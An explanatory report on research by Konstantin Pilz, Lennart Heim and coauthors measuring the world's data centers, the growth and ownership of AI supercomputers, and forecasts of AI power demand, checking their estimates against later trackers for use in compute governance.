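# Data Centers, AI Supercomputers and Power Demand: The Research of Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim and Its Use in Compute Governance

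## What is known about the world's large data centers, and why does it matter for governing AI?

A data center is a facility that houses large amounts of computer hardware, with the power supply, cooling, network connections and physical security the hardware needs. Online banking, email, video streaming and file storage all run from data centers. AI does too, but its requirements are unusually demanding because a large model needs thousands of processors working together.

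Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim have tried to measure the data centers and supercomputers that AI runs on. Their *Compute at Scale* (2023) surveys the data center industry, covering how many facilities exist, who owns them, what they contain and what might limit their growth. They then wrote two more reports with coauthors. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), published by the research organization Epoch AI, covers the leading machines, and *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025), published by the American policy institute RAND, covers electricity. All three works bear on compute governance, which is the use of computing hardware, and of information about it, to oversee or steer AI development.

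### Why study the buildings

Computing power, or compute, is a necessary input to AI, and better hardware is arguably the main driver of AI's recent progress. A large model needs hundreds to thousands of AI chips (processors built for the calculations of AI training and use, such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPU) with very fast links between them. Chips in those numbers are found almost exclusively in data centers. Pilz and Heim argue for studying the industry mainly because knowing where the large data centers are and who controls them shows which actors could, in principle, train a large model. They add that the industry's growth, which they thought unlikely to exceed 40% a year, limits how quickly AI can spread, and that governments might use these sites to monitor or regulate AI development.

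Pilz and Heim's counts cover places that could in principle hold a large AI cluster, far more than actually did. Only a small fraction of large data centers held a sizable AI cluster in 2023, and AI clusters sat in much the same buildings and servers as other computing, so Pilz and Heim did not try to split the industry into AI and non-AI parts. AI data centers have since become easier to distinguish because their hardware gives off so much heat that the cooling equipment extends outside the building. The *Methodology* of Epoch AI's data center tracker describes how analysts find sites in satellite images by looking for that equipment, the rows of backup generators and the electrical substation.

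### What a data center contains

The smallest working unit is the server, roughly a desktop computer without a screen or keyboard. Operators stack servers in racks, and each rack has its own power distribution unit and a network switch that connects it to the other racks. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server for AI work, holds eight H100 chips and can draw 10.2 kilowatts (kW). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a newer, denser NVIDIA rack with 72 chips that uses over 100 kW, about ten times as much as a common rack in a data center without AI.

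The racks are surrounded by what Pilz and Heim call the supporting infrastructure. Transformers lower electricity from the grid or an on-site power plant to a usable voltage. If the supply fails, batteries provide power for a few minutes until diesel generators start. The cooling system takes heat out of the server room and releases it outdoors, often by evaporating water. In 2023 most operators still cooled their hardware with air, and NVIDIA had designed even the H100 for air cooling. The experts Pilz consulted expected liquid cooling to spread, and it has done so in AI data centers.

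Published power figures for a site may refer to IT power, which feeds the computer hardware, or facility power, which also includes cooling and the losses in power conversion. Facility power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is ideally 1.0. At a PUE of 1.5, a site draws 1.5 megawatts (MW) for every megawatt that reaches the computers. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), puts the PUE of the big cloud companies' best sites at 1.1 to 1.2 and that of older or company-run sites at 1.5 to 1.7. Power capacity is the most a facility can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts (GW). Energy use also depends on how long the power is drawn. One gigawatt drawn continuously for a year comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

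### Owners, landlords and users

In an enterprise data center, a company or government owns both the building and the hardware in it. In a colocation data center, a specialized landlord provides the building, power, cooling and security, and customers install their own machines. A cloud company can operate in either kind of data center. It owns the hardware and rents out its use online to customers, who usually do not know where the machines are. When a cloud company rents space from a colocation landlord, the landlord, the cloud company and the customer whose model runs there all share one site.

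Pilz and Heim put enterprise sites at about 60% of the industry and colocation at 40%, based on an uncertain 2019 estimate that enterprise sites hosted 50 to 70% of all hardware. The split looks much the same today, though the owners have changed. According to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*, "hyperscale" operators, the largest cloud and internet companies, had 48% of world capacity at the end of 2025, nearly three-fifths of it in buildings they owned. Ordinary companies' own data centers had 32%, down from 56% in 2018, and other colocation had 20%. Counting the hyperscale operators' owned buildings with other companies' own data centers, and their rented space with colocation, gives a split of roughly 61% to 39%.

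The cloud business was already concentrated in 2023, when Amazon Web Services held 34% of the market, Microsoft Azure 21% and Google Cloud 11%. By 2025 the same three companies held 58% of hyperscale capacity, according to CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300 With AWS, Google, Microsoft Owning Over Half*. The 2025 figure is a share of megawatts, so it is not directly comparable with the 2023 market shares.

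A large data center can be owned by one company and used by another, which complicates governance. In Epoch AI's list of the largest AI sites, Amazon owns the New Carlisle campus in Indiana and Anthropic uses it, while Oracle owns the Abilene site in Texas and OpenAI uses it. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, a competing developer. These arrangements are public, but Epoch AI warns that the deal behind any given site is often secret, including how much of the site each customer uses. A regulator could use a register of buildings to identify owners such as Amazon and Oracle, but would need the rental contracts to identify the developers.

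### How Pilz and Heim made their estimates

Pilz spent about 400 hours on the project, half of them writing, with Heim as his mentor. He used public data and existing literature, spoke to industry experts, attended an industry conference in March 2023 and drew on an unfinished study by a consultant, William Hodkins. Pilz and Heim acknowledge that public data mainly covers smaller companies and colocation, whereas the technology giants build most of the large sites. The evidence is therefore weakest for the sites that matter most for AI. They focused on the United States and Europe and caution that their findings probably do not fully apply to China.

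They give their counts as 70% intervals, which leaves a three-in-ten chance that the true number lies outside.

| Facility power capacity | Central estimate | 70% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 MW | none given | 10,000–30,000 | Industry directories, with many sites presumed missing |
| Above 10 MW | about 500 | 335–1,325 | Sum of the two rows below |
| 10–100 MW | about 400 | 225–1,100 | Inferred from the count above 100 MW |
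| Above 100 MW | 140 | 110–225 | Company lists, allowances and an electricity check |

The top row is based on directories that disagree widely. One listed just under 5,000 data centers worldwide. Another listed 2,200 colocation sites, which implies 5,500 data centers in all if colocation makes up 40% of the total, and a third listed 8,500 colocation sites, which implies 21,250. Pilz and Heim do not show how they estimated the number between 10 and 100 MW, though an industry expert told them that the order of magnitude was probably right. The interval for all data centers above 10 MW adds the lower ends and the upper ends of the intervals for the two classes listed below it. That makes it wider than a true 70% interval, unless both counts err in the same direction.

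Pilz and Heim estimate that the data center industry uses about 45 GW of electricity on average, or 1 to 2% of the world's consumption. According to a footnote, about a third of that, 15 GW, went to cryptocurrency mining, which matters when counting the largest sites. For 2025 the IEA reports 485 TWh, an average of about 55 GW.

Pilz and Heim placed roughly a third of data centers in the United States, 25% in Europe and 20% in China. The European and Chinese figures match the revenue shares they quote, and they give no separate count of buildings for either region, so these two figures may be shares of revenue rather than of data centers. The American share is higher for large sites. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025) puts 54% of hyperscale capacity in the United States and about a third of the remainder each in Europe and China.

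### Counting the sites above 100 MW

Pilz and Heim began their estimate of 140 very large sites with disclosures from four companies. Meta reported 17 data centers in the United States and Google 24. An Amazon compliance certificate listed 29 under the label "Data center location", and Microsoft listed 14 under a similar label. Pilz and Heim assumed that at least 80% of these 84 sites exceeded 100 MW, which gives 67. They also assumed that China had half as many such sites as the large American companies, which brought the total to about 100. They reached 140 by adding sites from Apple, Oracle and other firms, along with some colocation campuses.

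Only the four company figures come from documents, and the authors had to guess that the Amazon and Microsoft labels referred to the largest campuses. They based the 80% share on a general impression from expert conversations and individual projects. They assume the Chinese half, and the appendix gives no evidence for it. The last step, from 100 to 140, has the weakest support, since they mention "scattered reports" of other large sites but give no count.

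Pilz and Heim checked their estimate of the number of sites above 100 MW against electricity use. Such sites probably use at most 22,500 MW, half of the industry's 45 GW. If they have an average capacity of 200 MW and run at half of it, each draws an average of 100 MW, so there can be at most 225 of them. This is also the upper end of Pilz and Heim's 70% interval.

The check is weaker than it looks because the 45 GW includes 15 GW of cryptocurrency mining, while the company lists contain no mining firms. Excluding mining lowers the ceiling to 150 sites, barely above the central estimate. But if the average site had 150 MW instead of 200, the ceiling without mining would be 200 sites. Together, the two methods support a figure in the low hundreds for 2023, but the exact ends of the interval are not very reliable.

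### From megawatts to chips

The natural measure of an AI data center would be its computing performance in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations its chips can carry out per second. (FLOP alone is a count of operations, which measures the size of a training run.) Operators hardly ever publish their data centers' performance. Pilz and Heim use power as a stand-in because it is easier to find out, whether from permits, company statements or visible equipment.

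Their example is a typical new data center of 20 MW. Dividing 20,000 kW by the 10.2 kW of one DGX H100 server gives about 1,960 servers, or roughly 16,000 H100s at eight chips per server. They call this a simplified estimate, and it is too high because it counts all 20 MW as server power. At a PUE of 1.2, only 16.7 MW would go to IT equipment. Epoch AI also adds 14% to the servers' power draw to account for other IT equipment. With both corrections, the site would hold about 11,500 chips.

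By the same conversion, one megawatt of IT power supports about 800 H100s, which cost around $32 million in 2023. The building and its infrastructure cost another $5 million to $15 million per megawatt. Epoch AI now estimates $26 million per megawatt for servers and networking and $12 million for construction and land. Few organizations can pay that for hundreds of megawatts, which is a large part of why information about data centers helps identify who can train large models.

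Power remains a rough proxy for computing capacity, for reasons that Pilz and Heim set out. Chips improve, so a megawatt supports more computing each year. The IEA finds that the performance per watt of leading AI chips has grown 30 to 40% annually over the past decade, doubling every two to three years. Facilities of the same age also differ in how much computing they get from a megawatt. Epoch AI compares sites by converting each one's performance into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it. In its figures from late November 2026, the Colossus 2 site in Memphis has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, and New Carlisle, which Amazon fills with its own chips, has about 790.

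Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80% of their power capacity. The capacity figures are also uncertain, since analysts often infer them from the number and size of rooftop cooling units. Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

### Growth since 2023

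Later trackers count different things, so their totals can't be compared directly with the figures in the 2023 table. *Data centers in the United States* (2026), by the commercial tracking firm Cleanview, notes that no government database exists and that some directories count single rooms while others count buildings. Cleanview lists 1,419 operating buildings in the United States, on campuses of every size.

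Even so, the number of very large data centers is clearly growing. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) lists 377 proposals worldwide between 2021 and 2025 for sites above 100 MW, 127 of them from 2025. Uptime, which certifies data centers, expects half to be built. That would be nearly 190 sites, more than Pilz and Heim's central estimate for all such sites in 2023.

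The size of large data centers has changed more than their number. Pilz and Heim used an average of 200 MW for the very large class. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW of IT power, and the 99 AI sites that Epoch AI tracks had a combined facility capacity of 20.4 GW. Epoch AI estimates that these sites account for 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

*Compute at Scale* set its threshold for large data centers at 10 MW because a site of that size could host a major training run in 2023. Because of this growth, a 10 MW site now has less than a hundredth of the power of the largest AI data center. The paper's estimate of 335 to 1,325 sites above the threshold is therefore a poor guide to who could train a leading model today, unless a developer were willing to spread the work across a great many of them.

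## How fast are the largest AI supercomputers growing, and who owns them?

Power capacity shows only which buildings could hold a large AI system. Two years after *Compute at Scale*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, again including Heim, studied the systems themselves in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers, meaning systems of AI chips on one campus that can train large models, to estimate how quickly the leading ones were growing, what they cost and who owned them.

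The Top500 list, the usual ranking of supercomputers, is of little use for tracking the growth and ownership of AI supercomputers. Owners submit their machines voluntarily, and cloud companies have little reason to interrupt paying work to run LINPACK, the test behind the ranking. Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022. LINPACK also uses 64-bit numbers, while AI work uses less precise 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which AI chips process much faster. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar LINPACK scores, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast at 8-bit work.

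### How Pilz and colleagues built the dataset

To enter the dataset, a system must contain AI chips and, when it started operating, must have had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at that time. The threshold therefore rises as leading systems become more powerful. It was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and was 2,000 in March 2025.

Limiting a system to one campus was a compromise. A single-building rule would have missed machines that span several buildings. A distance rule would have required exact locations, which the authors mostly lacked, and having no limit would have required details of network links that owners almost never publish. Under the campus rule, a developer that trains one model across several campuses appears in the data as the owner of several separate machines. Google DeepMind reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 this way, and OpenAI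 reportedly did the same with GPT-4.5.

The search was largely automated. Software ran Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" for every 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025, along with yearly searches country by country. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted system names and chip counts from them. After removing duplicates, the researchers checked the remaining 2,500 or so candidates by hand and looked up each system's chips, opening date, owner and location. They added machines from the Top500 and from Epoch AI's records of notable AI models, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong.

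The dataset contains 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025, plus 225 older ones. For the analysis, Pilz and colleagues removed likely duplicates, planned systems, doubtful reports and systems that might span several campuses. That left 470 systems, of which 389 had opened in 2019 or later. The growth rates are based on only the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten by 16-bit performance when they opened.

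Few owners publish what their machines cost. Where no published figure was available, the authors multiplied the price of the chips by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers, then subtracted 15% for bulk discounts. The estimated hardware cost of a whole system is therefore about 1.7 times the list price of its chips.

### Growth from 2019 to 2025

Pilz and colleagues fitted exponential trends to the leading machines, with these results:

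| Measure | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit FLOP/s) | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
| Number of AI chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
| Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× |
| Performance, company-owned systems only | 2.7× | 2.5–2.9× |
| Performance, public systems only | 1.9× | 1.6–2.2× |

The performance of the largest AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6× a year, which together gives roughly 2.5×. Power needs about doubled each year. By comparison, the fastest machine on the Top500 list improved by 1.45× a year between 1994 and 2023, measured in 64-bit performance.

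The leading AI supercomputer in 2019 was Summit, which served many branches of science at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It had 27,648 NVIDIA V100 chips, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars and required 13 MW of power. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, in Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI trained its Grok-3 model. Colossus had 200,000 chips, probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 of the newer H200s. Pilz and colleagues estimate that its hardware cost $7 billion and that it required 300 MW, as much power as 250,000 American households use.

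In 16-bit performance, Summit reached 3.46 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s and Colossus 1.98 × 10<sup>20</sup>, or 57 times as much. (A footnote in the paper puts Summit at 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup>, which is ten times too high. The sentence it belongs to correctly puts Colossus at more than 50 times Summit.)

The record rose 57-fold between June 2019 and March 2025, which is only about 2× a year, well short of 2.5×. Growth was also very uneven, with the record rising sevenfold in the first five years, to a Meta cluster with 24,576 H100s, before Colossus raised it eightfold in nine months. The 2.5× trend is fitted to new entrants to the top ten, and it is steeper because it starts with machines that opened in 2019, which excludes Summit, from 2018. Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 that lie well above their trend line, but left them out because their search for that period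 was much thinner. They acknowledge that including these machines would probably lower the growth rate for chip numbers.

The trend fits the growth in compute used to train AI models. The compute in a training run is the machine's speed multiplied by the run's duration, adjusted for how fully the chips are used. The speed of company-owned machines grew 3.0× a year, with each machine rated in its fastest number format, and the duration of the ten largest training runs grew 1.4× a year. Multiplying the two gives 4.2×, which matches the measured annual growth in training compute for the largest models. The largest company machines also had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs needed, which left developers plenty of capacity for experiments and for serving users.

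### How much the data miss

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover 10 to 20% of the capacity that meets their definition of an AI supercomputer. To reach this figure, they compared the data with public estimates of chip production and of large companies' chip purchases.

The data's coverage varies widely by chip and company. The data include roughly a fifth to a third of all H100s produced through 2024, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and hardly any of the reduced-performance chips that NVIDIA made for China. They cover 43% of Meta's reported H100s, about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. NVIDIA's customers often announce their purchases, while Google keeps its TPUs in its own data centers and has little reason to describe more than a few of them.

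The dataset's low overall coverage is less of a problem for the growth trends, because they depend only on the largest machines, which companies are more likely to publicize. The dataset contains a machine that the developer used or could plausibly have used for about half of the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. This check on coverage is partly circular, because three of the matching machines were added to the dataset only through reports of the training run itself.

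The 90% intervals in the table reflect the scatter among the 57 machines and cannot account for machines that nobody reported. At least one large system may be missing. Epoch AI's later list of record holders includes a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. That is more than three times the size of the Meta cluster that leads the 2025 dataset for June 2024. Google could have expanded the site over the summer, but the gap is where the dataset's coverage is weakest.

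Costs are much less certain than performance. The authors expect 90% of their cost estimates to be within a factor of about three of the true figure, which for Colossus means a range of roughly $2 billion to $22 billion. An error that affects all machines equally would not change the growth rate, but discounts may differ between machines. Summit's buyers reportedly got close to 50% off the chips, and most published costs come from public projects like it, while the costs of later company machines are estimates that assume a 15% discount. The true growth in hardware costs may therefore be somewhat below 1.9×.

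### From public laboratories to companies

In 2019 companies owned less than 40% of the performance in the dataset, and governments and universities owned about 60%. By March 2025 companies owned about 80%, and the share owned by governments and universities had fallen to about 15%. The rest belonged to mixed projects, which have owners from both sectors or are company projects that received more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

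Governments kept building supercomputers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the largest known public machine in 2025, with 22% of the performance of Colossus. It cost about $600 million, less than a tenth of the cost of Colossus. A government usually builds a few machines for research, while a large technology company may build dozens because it also has to run its models for millions of users.

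This finding is the least likely in the paper to result from missing data. Governments disclose far more about their machines than companies do, so better coverage would almost certainly raise the companies' share. Because companies disclose less, governments also know less about AI hardware as companies own more of it, so Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report key data about their infrastructure.

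Academic researchers can still rent company machines through the cloud. But renting more than a few thousand chips is often too expensive even for a short period, so many researchers work with smaller models.

### The United States and China

The United States had about 75% of the performance in the dataset in March 2025 and China about 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, all once prominent in supercomputing, had marginal shares. Pilz and colleagues attribute the American lead to the dominance of American companies in cloud computing and AI development. They expect the lead to last at least another six years, partly because the United States controls key steps in the supply of AI chips.

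They write that total performance in the United States is "almost 9 times larger than in China", but their own totals give lower ratios:

| Unit | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 850,000 | 110,000 | 7.7 |
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 9.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 4.8 |

The 75% and 15% shares are based on 16-bit performance, so they match the lower ratio. This part of the paper calculates H100-equivalents by comparing each system's performance at its lowest available precision with the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed. A system with only a 16-bit figure therefore counts for half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison. This may explain much of the difference between the ratios, because Chinese sources often report total performance without naming the chips.

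National shares also depend heavily on single machines. Colossus alone accounts for more than a fifth of the American total in 16-bit performance and slightly exceeds the dataset's total for China.

Pilz and colleagues consider the national shares reliable because they could check the Chinese data against estimates from the market research firm IDC. By that comparison, the dataset captured between 10 and 20% of China's 16-bit performance in every year from 2020 to 2024, about the same as its estimated coverage overall. But they found no comparable figure for any other country, and differences in coverage within that range could change the results substantially. If the data covered 20% of American capacity and 10% of Chinese capacity, the United States would have 2.4 times China's capacity instead of 4.8 times. With the coverage reversed, it would have 9.6 times. Uneven coverage could also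 distort changes over time. China's share appears to climb to about 40% at the start of 2022 before falling back, and the researchers are unsure whether that happened or whether it reflects gaps in their data.

Secrecy makes China's supercomputers especially hard to measure. American sanctions often followed Chinese announcements of new supercomputers, and owners who hold smuggled chips have a reason not to disclose them. The paper cites an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024. Federal Reserve staff (2026) who used the dataset treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds.

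National shares measure which government has physical jurisdiction over the hardware, but they are a much weaker guide to which country's developers can train large models. Many systems in the dataset are open to cloud customers in other countries, and some have foreign owners. A Chinese company, for example, can rent chips in a data center outside China. Epoch AI notes in its work on smuggling that American export controls generally permit this as long as the customer passes sanctions checks and complies with restrictions on use.

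### Chips, owners and countries in late 2026

Epoch AI has since retired the dataset, which it had renamed "GPU clusters", and directs users to its satellite-based tracker of AI data centers. It has also begun to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers sell, who buys them and where they end up. Because these estimates are based on sales rather than announcements, they include chips in machines their owners have not described publicly. They are still estimates, because Epoch AI assigns chips to owners mainly from analysts' research, company statements and financial disclosures.

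Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, reported that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. The dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues included the equivalent of about one million H100s as of March 2025.

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found that the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. It grew roughly 6× in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not consider them statistically significant and notes that the data did not yet include sales of Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

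The nine months in that title and the nine months in the 2025 paper refer to different things. Pilz and colleagues measured the performance of the leading individual supercomputers, while Juniewicz and You measured new sales of all AI chips worldwide. The world's total stock of AI compute, a third measure, grew 2.6× in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published in November 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the stock had grown by an average of 3.3× a year since 2022, a higher rate because it includes the surge of 2023.

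The largest single sites have recently grown faster than chip sales, which grew 2.5× a year, and the total stock, which grew 2.6×. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since Colossus opened in 2024, or grown about 3.3× a year. The 2025 paper's trend implied that the leading machine would have 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 and one million in June 2027. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 had nearly 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI. The paper's projection uses 16-bit performance and Epoch AI now uses 8-bit, but the resulting difference is too small to explain the gap.

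The paper projected that if the trends it found continued to 2030, the leading supercomputer would use two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. Chip supply looks unlikely to prevent this. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Ownership has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That 71% excludes smaller cloud companies, xAI and all Chinese firms, so the 80% that Pilz and colleagues reported for all companies was probably too low, as they suspected. Google was the largest owner, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts its share at about 25% of all compute sold since 2022. Three quarters of that share was in TPUs, chips that the 2025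 dataset mostly missed.

Newer evidence largely supports the national shares. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports estimates, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The method works because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explained in the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China had 18% of the chips by number, but many were weaker models.

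The customs data and the 2025 dataset have little in common as sources, but both put the American share at around three quarters, which is good evidence that the 2025 figure was about right. China's 10% is lower than the paper's 15%, but the choice of unit could explain this, since the paper's own totals put China at no more than 11% in H100-equivalents. The gap between the United States and China is even larger in the size of single machines. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is half of what Colossus had in March 2025.

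Who uses the compute remains the hardest part to establish. Most leading developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Even where they do, the owner's total is a poor measure of the developer's share. Epoch AI points out that Google's compute serves Google DeepMind, the company's other products and outside cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore presents separate estimates for five leading developers, including OpenAI. Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, although their share is growing.

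## How much electricity will AI need, and how have the forecasts held up?

Electricity can limit both the size of the machine a company can build at one site and the amount of AI hardware the world can run. A single site needs a large supply at one point on the grid, or its own generators. All AI data centers together need enough power plants and transmission lines. The forecasts for single sites extend the past growth of the leading machines and training runs, while RAND's forecast for the total starts from chip production. Nearly all these forecasts are for power capacity rather than energy used over a year.

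### Power for a single site

Pilz and colleagues had owners' power figures for only 15% of the systems in their supercomputer dataset. For the rest, they multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.03 to cover other IT equipment, then by an estimated PUE for the year, which falls from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so the 200,000 chips in Colossus need 140 MW, and the two multipliers raise that to about 312 MW, which the paper rounds to 300 MW. For systems with both reported and estimated figures, the correlation between the two was 0.97, although a high correlation would not rule out an error that affects every estimate equally.

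By these figures, the power needs of the leading machines grew 2.0× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.6× to 2.2×. Performance grew 2.5× a year and performance per watt 1.34×. Dividing 2.5 by 1.34 gives 1.9, close to the measured power trend, as expected when efficiency is calculated as performance divided by power. The power needed for a given level of performance fell about 25% a year. Nearly all of this efficiency gain came from newer chips, since cooling and power conversion were already efficient.

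To project the trend to 2030, Pilz and colleagues multiplied Colossus's 300 MW by the growth rate for each year and got 9 GW for June 2030. Five exact doublings would give 9.6 GW, so they seem to have used five yearly steps at slightly less than 2.0×. But June 2030 is five and a quarter years after March 2025, and doubling every year over the whole period gives about 11 GW. The uncertainty in the growth rate changes the result much more. At 1.6× a year the leading machine would need 3.5 GW, and at 2.2× nearly 19 GW. Pilz and colleagues call the method simplistic and its results rough.

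Two other forecasts concern the largest training run. In *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, Pilz, Heim and their coauthor Mahmood projected that training could need up to 1 GW in a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. The other forecast comes from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, which worked with Epoch AI. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) starts from about 100 MW in early 2025 and breaks the growth down into three factors:

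- The compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.2× a year.
- Hardware does 33 to 52% more computing per watt each year. The upper figure assumes that developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.
- Training runs become 10 to 20% longer each year, which spreads the work over more days and so requires fewer chips at once.

Dividing the first factor by middle values for the other two gives power growth of about 2.6× a year, with a range of 2.2× to 2.9×. That is faster than the 2.2× EPRI measured for 2018 to 2025 because EPRI expects the duration of leading runs, which had been growing by about 50% a year, to grow more slowly. Many runs already last around 100 days, and a run that started later on better hardware would outperform one that took more than 14 or 15 months. EPRI concedes that if durations stop growing, developers may scale up compute more slowly, and power would then grow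 more slowly too.

| Forecast | What it covers | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Largest AI supercomputer | 2 GW | 9 GW |
| RAND | Training in a single location | up to 1 GW | up to 8 GW |
| EPRI | Largest training run | 1–2 GW | 4–16 GW |

So far, the largest sites have exceeded the 2025 trend. The trend implied that the leading machine would need about 950 MW of facility power by early November 2026. At that time, Epoch AI estimated IT power at 1,037 MW for New Carlisle, 946 MW for Colossus 2 and 824 MW for Abilene. Epoch AI normally converts IT power to facility power by multiplying by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for other owners, which gives about 1,240 MW for New Carlisle and 1,320 MW for Colossus 2. Both sites would still be above the trend with the PUE of 1.10 that Pilz and colleagues used for 2025. Later in November, Epoch AI's figure for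 Colossus 2 rose to 1,246 MW of IT power.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for IT power at one site has grown about 2.3× a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months. The record for computing capacity grew about 3.3× a year over nearly the same period. The ratio of these growth rates, about 1.4, matches the 40% annual improvement in energy efficiency that Epoch AI finds for AI hardware.

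RAND's 1 GW for 2028 therefore looks low, although a training run need not occupy a whole site.

The sites now under construction would bring the record back to the trend. The largest that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW of facility power, in the second quarter of 2028. The paper projected 2 GW for June 2028, and exact doubling from March 2025 would give 2.9 GW. No site on Epoch AI's list comes close to the 9 GW projected for 2030, but this is weak evidence against the projection. The list includes only projects where construction has started, and according to Epoch AI the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

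A 9 GW site would still need more electricity than any American power plant can generate. The largest has a capacity of around 7 GW (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main constraint on larger machines and to push companies toward distributed training.

### RAND's forecast for all AI data centers

RAND bases its forecast of total AI power demand on chip supply. It starts with the power capacity that the world's existing AI chips need and adds the capacity for each year's new chips. EPRI reports that RAND estimated 10.7 GW for the start of 2025. Electricity use gives a similar figure. AI servers used about 15% of the 415 TWh that data centers consumed in 2024, or 7 GW on average. If the servers ran at 70% of their maximum power, their capacity was about 10 GW.

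From there, RAND projected growth to 21 GW in 2025, 68 GW in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites the 2025 figure. The 2030 figure is about a quarter of the capacity of all American power plants today.

The growth rate behind these figures comes from a 2024 study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who estimated that AI chip production could grow by 30 to 100% a year, with a middle estimate of 70%. RAND's figures are consistent with applying the 70% to each year's additions. Adding about 10 GW in 2025, 17.5 GW in 2026 and 30 GW in 2027 brings the total to 68 GW, the same as RAND's figure. Continuing at that rate to the end of 2030 gives about 350 GW, slightly more than RAND's 327 GW.

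The 2030 figure is thus an extrapolation of demand. It depends on chip production growing at nearly the same rate for five more years, so that the chips made in 2030 need about 14 times as much power as those made in 2025. It also depends on buyers wanting all those chips and finding places with enough power to run them. RAND's title states the growth condition with the words "Under Exponential Growth".

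EPRI's forecast for the world is much lower, at over 100 GW in 2030, up from 10 GW in 2025. It assigns half of the total to the United States, which gives growth from 5 GW to over 50 GW. EPRI compared four ways of projecting the world total:

| Basis of EPRI's projection | Annual growth | World in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip production | 70% | 140 GW |
| Power needs of installed NVIDIA chips | 64% | 120 GW |
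| Big cloud companies' investment, growing as in 2025 | 40% | 100 GW |
| The same investment, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts it | 5% | 60 GW |

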